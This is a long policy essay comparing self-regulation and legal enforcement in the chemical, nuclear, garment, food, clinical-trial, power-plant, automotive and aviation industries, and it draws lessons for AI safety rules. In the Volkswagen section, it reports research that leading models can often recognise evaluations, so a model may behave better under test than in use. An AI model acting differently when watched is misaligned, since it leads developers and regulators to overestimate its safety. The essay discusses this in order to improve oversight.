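Competing companies in other industries have regulated themselves for decades, so researchers have results to measure. Self-regulation means a company or industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance, though most programmes also involve outsiders. American chemical companies and nuclear operators each set up a programme after a disaster. Clothing brands joined two rival agreements on factory safety in Bangladesh, the Accord and the Alliance. In England, food and drink companies made health pledges under the government's Responsibility Deal.

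| Programme | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What a breach could cost | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemicals, 1989) | Trade association | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, which never happened | Toxic emissions and accidents |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US, 1979) | Operators and the institute | The institute's staff and engineers from other operators | Embarrassment, insurance trouble, a regulator's attention | Emergency shutdowns, output, radiation doses |
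| Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Brands and unions | Independent engineers | Binding arbitration | Repairs completed |
| Bangladesh Alliance (2013) | Brands | Engineers the Alliance approved | Mostly bad publicity | Repairs completed |
| Responsibility Deal (England, 2011) | Government and industry | The companies themselves | Bad publicity at most | Pledges delivered, salt intake |

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

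A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most Americans did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so a careless company could damage the rest. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded by making its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

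*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the industry's association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the report.

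King and Lenox studied whether this led to real change or to symbolic compliance, which means adopting the policies and offices a rule requires without changing the conduct it targets. They took the emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

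Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies. That test had little data to draw on, because few companies joined or left the programme after 1990.

The change after 1990 also looks bad for the programme. Non-members' emissions started to fall roughly 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. This may be because the programme turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

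### Who joins a voluntary programme

Companies that join a voluntary programme, like countries that sign a treaty, may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. This selection bias can also make a helpful programme look useless, if companies join because they are struggling with pollution and hope to learn from others.

To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for something that would push a company to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, and used the circumstances of the company's other plants. An earlier version of their paper gives Dow Chemical as an example. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not by itself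 change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the more likely cause.

In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of lost progress.

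The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. If Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, pollution there would rise, and the method would wrongly count that rise as an effect of Responsible Care. In the earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured pollution per employee and found no reliable average effect in most of their tests, and increases of 7–9% in several. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, although reducing pollution was the programme's stated aim.

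King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme could make matters worse. Membership makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders, and after an accident a company can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. So a company that joins to escape pressure has less reason to improve.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The programme apparently helped where companies already had a selfish reason to improve. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

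Self-regulation also protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. Investors may have been right to feel reassured about accidents. But King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving their reputation, whether or not they pollute less. This differs from a fishery, where fishermen who overfish lose their own catch.

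### What outside certification added

The trade association knew people doubted its members' self-reports. In 2002 it announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member, and it launched the certification system in 2005. This is a rare chance to see what happens when a voluntary programme keeps its members but changes who checks them.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members of a voluntary program with non-members before and after third-party certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no detectable effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

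The most likely reason is that the auditors checked members' management systems rather than their pollution. In a draft of the emissions study, also titled *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that members needed a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of pollution. The private auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution, but an auditor who checks only a management system can honestly approve a plant that has not reduced its pollution.

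According to the draft, by 2002 the law required 75% of what members originally had to do under Responsible Care, up from 13% in 1988. Certification may therefore have had little left to improve. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, a similar international certificate, did find that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. But those facilities had chosen to get certified. Although the researchers tried to account for that, Responsible Care is a better test of what happens when reluctant companies must get certified too.

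An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake, because it is much easier to confirm that the company has a procedure to test for dangerous capabilities than to find out whether the tests would catch one.

### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member ever since. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history, takes its title from the operators' fear that an accident at any one plant could end the industry.

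According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the institute and the operators together write performance objectives that often go beyond the law. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators then visit each plant. The operator's chief executive hears the findings in person and receives a numerical rating. The institute keeps the reports confidential, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's score, so those with bad scores had to sit among colleagues whose business they were endangering.

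The ratings also mattered financially. Most operators belong to a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and have told INPO to let the insurer read their reports. INPO can also suspend a member, which would limit the company's access to insurance, but by 2007 it had never needed to do so.

In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level.

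It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade body, NEI, attributes later improvements to INPO, but also to the operators' own safety culture, a strong public regulator and the regulator's focus on the most serious risks. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem with programmes in concentrated industries, where nearly all the companies sign up at about the same time. The same problem applies to AI safety frameworks.

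### The Peach Bottom plant

The history of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could and could not do alone. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long letter about the plant. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

According to the letter, INPO's inspectors noticed declining performance in December 1984 and warned the chief executive. A year later they gave Peach Bottom their lowest rating, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". He thought the managers' response was so defensive that he wrote to the chief executive again. INPO sent another team in April 1986 and raised the rating by one step after an inspection that autumn.

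The NRC was not much more successful at this stage. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by operators, and that November the commission's chairman met the chief executive privately to express concern. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators heard allegations that almost all the control-room operators had slept or failed to pay attention at some point, and some had played video games.

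After the shutdown, INPO had much more influence because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. Managers blamed the operators, but INPO told a committee of the board in August that any improvements were unlikely to last unless the company's leadership changed its approach. In September it again gave the plant its lowest rating. When inspectors presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. Pate then sent his letter to the board. According to the campaign group TMIA (2019), INPO called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in its report, and Austin resigned on 3 February 1988.

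INPO's inspectors had found the problems more than two years before the shutdown, so peer inspection worked well for detecting them. But private warnings, bad ratings and a modest public fine did not fix them. The company replaced its leadership only after the regulator's shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money, and by then INPO's criticism gave the board a clear account of what was wrong.

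INPO's inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO later called the incident a defining moment for the industry and blamed it on shortcomings in the plant's safety culture, which INPO's programme was meant to detect.

### Why other industries find INPO hard to copy

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, name several advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored INPO therefore had to consider that the NRC might find out.

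The nuclear operators also had a financial reason to improve safety, which probably mattered as much. A plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, so many safety improvements eventually paid for themselves, whereas cutting a chemical plant's emissions often just costs money. Better security and more reliable models help AI developers sell their products, but holding back a finished model does not. There are no more AI developers than there were nuclear operators, but they compete much harder than local electricity monopolies did.

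After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman told reporters that the new body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The oil industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, on the grounds that lobbying would undermine its objectivity. An AI safety institute that depended on the companies' lobbyists would have trouble delivering a report like the one on Peach Bottom.

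### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without warning about its structure. Within three months, two groups of brands had made rival promises to make Bangladeshi garment factories safer, one of which was much easier to enforce than the other.

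The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between clothing brands, mostly European, and two international union federations. No law required a brand to sign it. A brand that signed had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs that independent engineers called for, and to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. The engineers' reports were public. If a brand failed in its duties, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision.

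The two federations used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that the brands had not done enough to get factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs. But the brands and the independent directors they had invited controlled the Alliance, and unions had no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration over unsafe factories.

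By the end of 2018, the enforceable Accord and the company-led Alliance each reported that their factories had finished roughly nine-tenths of the repairs, which suggests that enforceability was not decisive. Labour groups argued that the Alliance was too willing to describe late repairs as on track. Even allowing for that, the Alliance achieved far more than the brands' ordinary audits had before 2013.

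Competition with the Accord may explain part of the Alliance's results. The two groups used similar engineering standards and shared some factories, and journalists and campaigners constantly compared them. A brand that had publicly refused to sign the Accord had good reason to show that its alternative worked. So we can't tell from these figures how well an unenforceable promise would have worked without an enforceable one alongside it. The brands also chose which group to join, which again introduces selection bias.

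The two programmes differ more clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed in 2018 as planned, and its much smaller successor soon ran into legal trouble in Bangladesh. The Accord's signatories agreed to another binding term in 2018, then to an international version in 2021 that later expanded to Pakistan. As parties to the contract, the unions had a reason to demand renewal and the standing to negotiate it. AI developers mostly make their promises to the public at large, so nobody in particular can insist that they renew them.

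### England's Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Industry representatives helped write the list, and companies reported their own progress and faced no penalty for falling short. Several health organisations, including the Royal College of Physicians, refused from the start to support the alcohol pledges.

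The government paid for an independent evaluation by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and their colleagues reported in 2015 that many of the companies' actions had probably been under way before they signed. The pledges also favoured measures such as giving customers information, and avoided those with the best evidence behind them, such as raising the price of alcohol. A company could therefore keep its promise in full while doing little more than it would have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues described the same pattern in arms treaties.

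Salt allows a closer comparison because England had a different voluntary programme before 2011. The Food Standards Agency, a public body, set salt targets for different kinds of food, monitored companies' progress and publicly pressed those that lagged. Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that between 2003 and 2010 men's average daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams each year and women's by 0.12 grams. From 2011 to 2014, under the Responsibility Deal, the yearly falls were only 0.11 and 0.07 grams. The researchers estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2017.

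Those estimates may be too high, because the slowdown might have happened anyway if companies had already made the easy reductions. But neither programme could fine companies for using too much salt. The main change was that a public agency stopped deciding how fast companies should cut salt and checking whether they did, and progress roughly halved. This suggests that an outside body can make voluntary rules work better even without formal penalties, provided it sets clear targets and measures what companies do.

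### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The comparisons so far are between whole programmes, which differ in many ways at once. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) compared American industrial facilities that had all made much the same promise to police themselves, and asked when that promise led to better compliance. The facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and made the promise by using the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. Under this policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties for a facility that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another.

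Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators kept a close watch on them and on their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions.

Short and Toffel use companies' motives to explain why inspections and threats have different effects, even though inspections matter partly because they can lead to penalties. A company that promises to police itself because it thinks it should can go on thinking so while inspectors visit, and it can see that they visit its rivals too. A company that a regulator has just threatened makes the promise to end the threat, so the promise has served its purpose once it is made. This supports the advice in responsive regulation to start with persuasion.

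Selection is another possible explanation. Regulators presumably threaten the facilities they already suspect, and a facility that comes forward unprompted may already have had better managers. Threatened facilities would then have broken their promises because they were already troubled, not because they were threatened. This objection is weaker against the finding about surveillance, because regulators also watch troubled facilities more closely, which should have made surveillance look less effective than it was.

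Short and Toffel found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, so such programmes can fill up with the companies they are least able to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's sense of duty but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

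Most AI safety frameworks meet only one of Short and Toffel's two conditions. The leading developers adopted the frameworks before any regulator had threatened to punish companies without one, but no public authority was regularly inspecting the developers at that time.

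## How legal mandates have worked in other industries

When a safety rule becomes law, a public authority can punish companies that break it, but it might not do so. American law requires researchers to publish the results of many clinical trials and sets heavy penalties for failing to, but officials had fined nobody under it by mid-2026. Another American law limits the sulphur dioxide that power plants emit, and a plant that breaks it automatically owes a heavy penalty.

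### The duty to report clinical trials

A company or university that tests a treatment on patients may prefer not to publish a disappointing result, and the results doctors see then make treatments look better than they are. In 2007, Congress required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of taking the last main measurement. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a detailed rule settled most of the disagreement in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

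The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor for each day its clinical trial results are late. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026) puts the maximum at $15,107 a day. A sponsor that was a year late could in theory owe $5.5 million, over five times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) measured how often sponsors complied, using the rule's definitions to identify the trials it covered in the full registry. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and either on time or late for 63.8%. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

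Companies had about three times the odds universities had of reporting on time, after adjustment for other differences. The US government did worst, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Many companies submitted results just before the deadline, so they were evidently paying attention to it. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

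Reporting has since improved only slightly, if at all. In April, FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law and past their deadline had no results on the site. About 70% had some, compared with 64% in 2019, but the two counts used different methods and the newer one doesn't show how many results arrived on time. The law was more than 18 years old, and the agency had just sent reminders asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers for "voluntary compliance".

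The FDA normally starts with a warning letter, which it calls a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and then a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines in any of those eight cases. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

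When a campaign group asked the FDA to send at least 250 warning letters a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them, the agency refused to commit to either (FDA, 2024). It explained that no software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must prove the violation, offer a hearing before a judge and perhaps defend several appeals. The same staff also have other safety work to do.

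These burdens are real, but they don't explain why the FDA sent so few letters. DeVito and his colleagues could identify thousands of likely violations from public data, and the law makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. The letters also work. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues obtained 57 letters about missing information and found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to supply it.

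This is a much better result than for paper mills, where Shimshack and Ward found that warnings had no detectable effect. That is probably because a sponsor already has the results and only needs some staff time to post them, whereas a mill may have to buy equipment. The result also fits the view of Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, that most lapses come from staff turnover and unclear responsibility. FDA commissioner Marty Makary instead blames companies that hide bad results, and he may be right about some of the trials that stay unreported for years.

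A law can influence people even when nobody enforces it. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered, but for only 177 of the other 687. The law probably accounts for only part of this gap, because covered trials differ from others in ways that also affect reporting, such as who pays for them.

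Hardly anyone in medicine defends hiding results, and international ethical codes require publication. The duty to report is therefore close to a rule that people accept but nobody enforces, and the two sides of the debate about AI commitments disagree most about rules of that kind. People who expect accepted rules to last would have predicted an on-time reporting rate above 41%, especially since posting results costs little. But a profession can accept a duty even when some of its hospitals and companies make nobody responsible for it, and the response to the letters suggests that many sponsors needed only a reminder that someone was checking.

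### Sulphur dioxide and the automatic penalty

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to reduce these emissions, and the first plants came under its limits in 1995. The government issues a fixed number of allowances for each year, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants can sell or save the allowances they don't need. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* describes a yearly check that each plant's account holds at least one allowance for every ton it emitted.

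Most plants measure those tons with instruments in the smokestack that record how concentrated the gas is and how fast the exhaust flows. The company runs the instruments itself, but it has to test them regularly against a separate measurement and send the hourly data to the EPA. If an instrument breaks down, the company must fill the gap with an estimate. The estimate is higher the longer the gap lasts and the less reliable the instrument has been, up to the most the plant could have emitted, so the company has nothing to gain from a broken monitor.

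A plant that is short of allowances must pay a fixed sum for each excess ton "without demand", meaning no official has to decide to pursue the payment. EPA (2025) set the penalty at $5,053 a ton for 2025. The plant must also surrender further allowances.

Power plants have complied almost completely with US rules on sulfur dioxide (SO2). *SO2 Emissions from Power Plants Continue to Decrease* (2009) reports that all 3,572 generating units held enough allowances to cover their emissions in 2008, and that emissions were 52% lower than in 1990. EPA's *Progress Report* again shows 100% compliance in 2022.

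The deterrence formula explains much of this. In the programme's early years, an allowance typically cost $100 to $200, and the penalty started at $2,000. Buying one more allowance at $200 was cheaper for a plant than breaking the rule if the chance of paying the penalty was above 10%. The monitors and the yearly check brought that chance close to 100%. The FDA's daily fine is also large compared with the cost of posting results, but the chance of paying it has so far been close to zero.

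When a rule is cheap to follow, compliance now is weak evidence of compliance later, and allowances have sold for less than a dollar in recent auctions. The end of 2005 was a better test, because the price of an allowance briefly rose above $1,500, about half the penalty at the time. Plants still complied. If their odds of being penalized had been as low as those of trial sponsors, many would have had good reason not to comply.

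The program deserves less credit for the fall in pollution than for plants' compliance with the rule. The economists Denny Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero (1998) showed that much of the early reduction came from cheaper rail transport, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable in the Midwest. Trading also made the rule easier to keep, because a plant that could not cut its own emissions could pay another plant to cut more. A comparable rule for dangerous AI models would make no sense, because extra caution at one company would not offset a catastrophe caused by another.

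Penalties could be automatic because regulators could measure what the law aimed to reduce. Everyone agreed on what a ton of sulphur dioxide was, and regulators could compare a plant's total emissions with its allowances. The EPA did not have to prove that a company had been careless or that its emissions had harmed a particular lake. EPA (2023) calls public data a cornerstone of the programs' success, since outsiders could make the same comparison.

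But measuring compliance is not enough. Anyone can look up whether a sponsor has posted its trial results, yet the FDA still has to choose whether to act, whereas Congress took that kind of choice away from the EPA.

### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

Car exhaust is about as easy to measure as smokestack emissions, and American limits on it are strict. The difference is that regulators mostly measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

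Volkswagen's software switched the pollution controls fully on during emissions tests and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The EPA failed to detect Volkswagen's fraud for six years. Each year it tested only a few dozen cars that had already gone on sale, and it tested them in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered the fraud by accident. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's emissions centre, the group expected diesels sold in America to be clean and wanted to use them to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It paid the university to measure the exhaust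 of two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road. The BMW mostly stayed near the limit, but the Volkswagens far exceeded it.

The university delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators' power to keep a product off the market forced the admission, just as it had forced the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to change its leadership.

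Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and paid $1.5 billion to settle the government's civil claims, a total of about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. It also had to buy back or repair those cars. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports that the emissions scandal affected 11 million cars worldwide and that the chief executive resigned within days. By early 2020 Volkswagen put the total cost at about €31 billion.

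A fine that large should have deterred almost anyone who expected to pay it. The people responsible presumably thought they would not be caught, and for six years they weren't. A few unannounced tests on ordinary roads would have done more to prevent the fraud than larger fines.

Safety tests of AI models have a similar weakness, which can arise even if nobody intends to cheat. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often tell when they were being evaluated. A model that behaves better during tests would lead both its developer and the regulator to overestimate its safety. Outsiders can test a released model in realistic conditions, as the university did with the cars, but they need the developer's permission to test a model that is used only internally.

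### Boeing and the checking of its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of the manufacturers to do part of the work for it. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such people individually, and they answered more directly to its own engineers.

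The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed it back down. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. The software relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

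Investigators from several countries' aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because Boeing had not updated important documents after changing the design. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while it still believed the system worked only at high speed.

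Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. A congressional investigation published in 2020 cited a 2016 internal survey of the employees who did the FAA's checking, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from the company.

Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX came to $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was only $244 million, less than one day of the company's 2018 revenue. The worldwide grounding of the aircraft, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost Boeing around $20 billion.

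Boeing shared its regulator's most important aim, preventing crashes, just as AI developers share the aim of avoiding a catastrophe. Sharing that aim was not enough, because the people making decisions did not believe they were risking a crash. They thought they were making a small change to a familiar aircraft, and they saw a cost in drawing attention to it. A company that has persuaded itself a risk is negligible will not be deterred by a fine or even the prospect of ruin.

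Companies can sometimes check themselves. American aviation became very safe over the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees to check safety, and no regulator could hire enough experts to replace them all. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept this system but gave the FAA more control over which employees do the checking and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Similarly, auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

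### Symbolic and creative compliance

Volkswagen and Boeing deceived their regulators, but companies can also defeat the purpose of a law without lying. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied one way they do this, called symbolic compliance, in American workplaces. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but did not spell out what employers had to do. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up complaint procedures. These were visible and fairly cheap, and managers could point to them in court.

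Edelman and her colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the existence of such offices and procedures as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, companies had helped define what counted as complying with the law. AI laws built around developers' own safety frameworks could let developers do this more directly.

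Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management. Employers that made specific people responsible for the results made more progress. An AI company's safety committee could likewise help or do little, and a regulator can't tell which from the company's organisation chart.

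The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet described a different technique, creative compliance, in which a company follows the wording of a rule to escape its purpose. She mainly studied tax and accounting, but Volkswagen's response to its emissions scandal is a clear example. European law banned devices that weakened a car's pollution controls, except those needed to protect the engine. Volkswagen's repair for its European diesels removed the software that recognised tests, but the new software kept the pollution controls fully effective only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. The company argued that reducing them at other temperatures was necessary to protect the engine.

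Germany's vehicle authority approved the repair. But average temperatures in much of Europe are below 15°C for most of the year, so the exception would have applied more often than the rule. In July 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions doesn't qualify for the exception.

Precise rules encourage creative compliance because companies can see exactly where the limit lies, while vague rules encourage symbolic compliance because nobody can say what would be enough. The Acid Rain Program largely avoided both problems because its precise rule applied to the pollution itself, at all times and with few exceptions. A law that applied only to AI models "released to the public" would also be precise, but a developer could comply fully while keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

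### Which of these conditions AI safety rules meet

| Case | Who wrote the rule | How measurable it was | Who checked | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial results | Congress and health agencies | Easy to see if results are missing, harder to confirm that the law applies | FDA, rarely | Up to $15,107 a day, none imposed by mid-2026 | 41% on time in 2019, about 30% still missing in 2026 |
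| Acid Rain Program | Congress and EPA | Very, with hourly readings | Company monitors, with data checks by EPA | Fixed sum per excess ton, automatic | Near-complete compliance |
| Volkswagen diesels | Congress, EPA and California | Very, but mostly in a predictable test | Company and EPA laboratories, then outside researchers | $4.3 billion to the US government, plus buybacks and repairs | Six years of undetected cheating |
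| Boeing 737 MAX | Congress and FAA | Partly, with much expert judgement | Boeing employees under FAA supervision | $244 million criminal penalty, plus compensation and grounding | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Employment discrimination | Congress | Poorly, since motives are hard to observe | Courts, after complaints | Damages | Many new policies and offices, mixed effects |
| European diesel repairs | EU legislators | Emissions very, the engine exception poorly | National authorities, then courts | Lawsuits and further repairs | Controls weakened in cool weather |

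AI safety rules meet several of the conditions that made enforcement work in other industries. A regulator can monitor a handful of frontier developers far more easily than thousands of clinical trial sponsors. Some of the new legal duties, such as publishing a safety framework or filing a report by a deadline, are as easy to check as the duty to report trial results. Legislators could attach an automatic daily penalty to those duties, so that nobody would have to decide whether to go to court over a late report.

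Above all, AI regulators lack an agreed measure of danger, comparable to tons of sulphur dioxide for air pollution. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not settle whether they would really help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator would struggle to prove in court that such a model had crossed a threshold, so a developer would be unlikely to face a penalty, however large the fine.

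Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, and some rules use it to define which models they cover. This is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but computing power is only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A company could also have a harmless large model and a dangerous small one. Regulators could therefore strictly enforce a limit on computing power and still not know whether a particular model's safeguards were good enough.

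Legislators have more control over the other missing conditions. Developers still design and run many of the tests, as Boeing's employees did, and outsiders often need the developer's permission to examine a model before release. A law could require developers to give access to testers they did not choose, and to let those testers run tests that are new to both the developer and the model.

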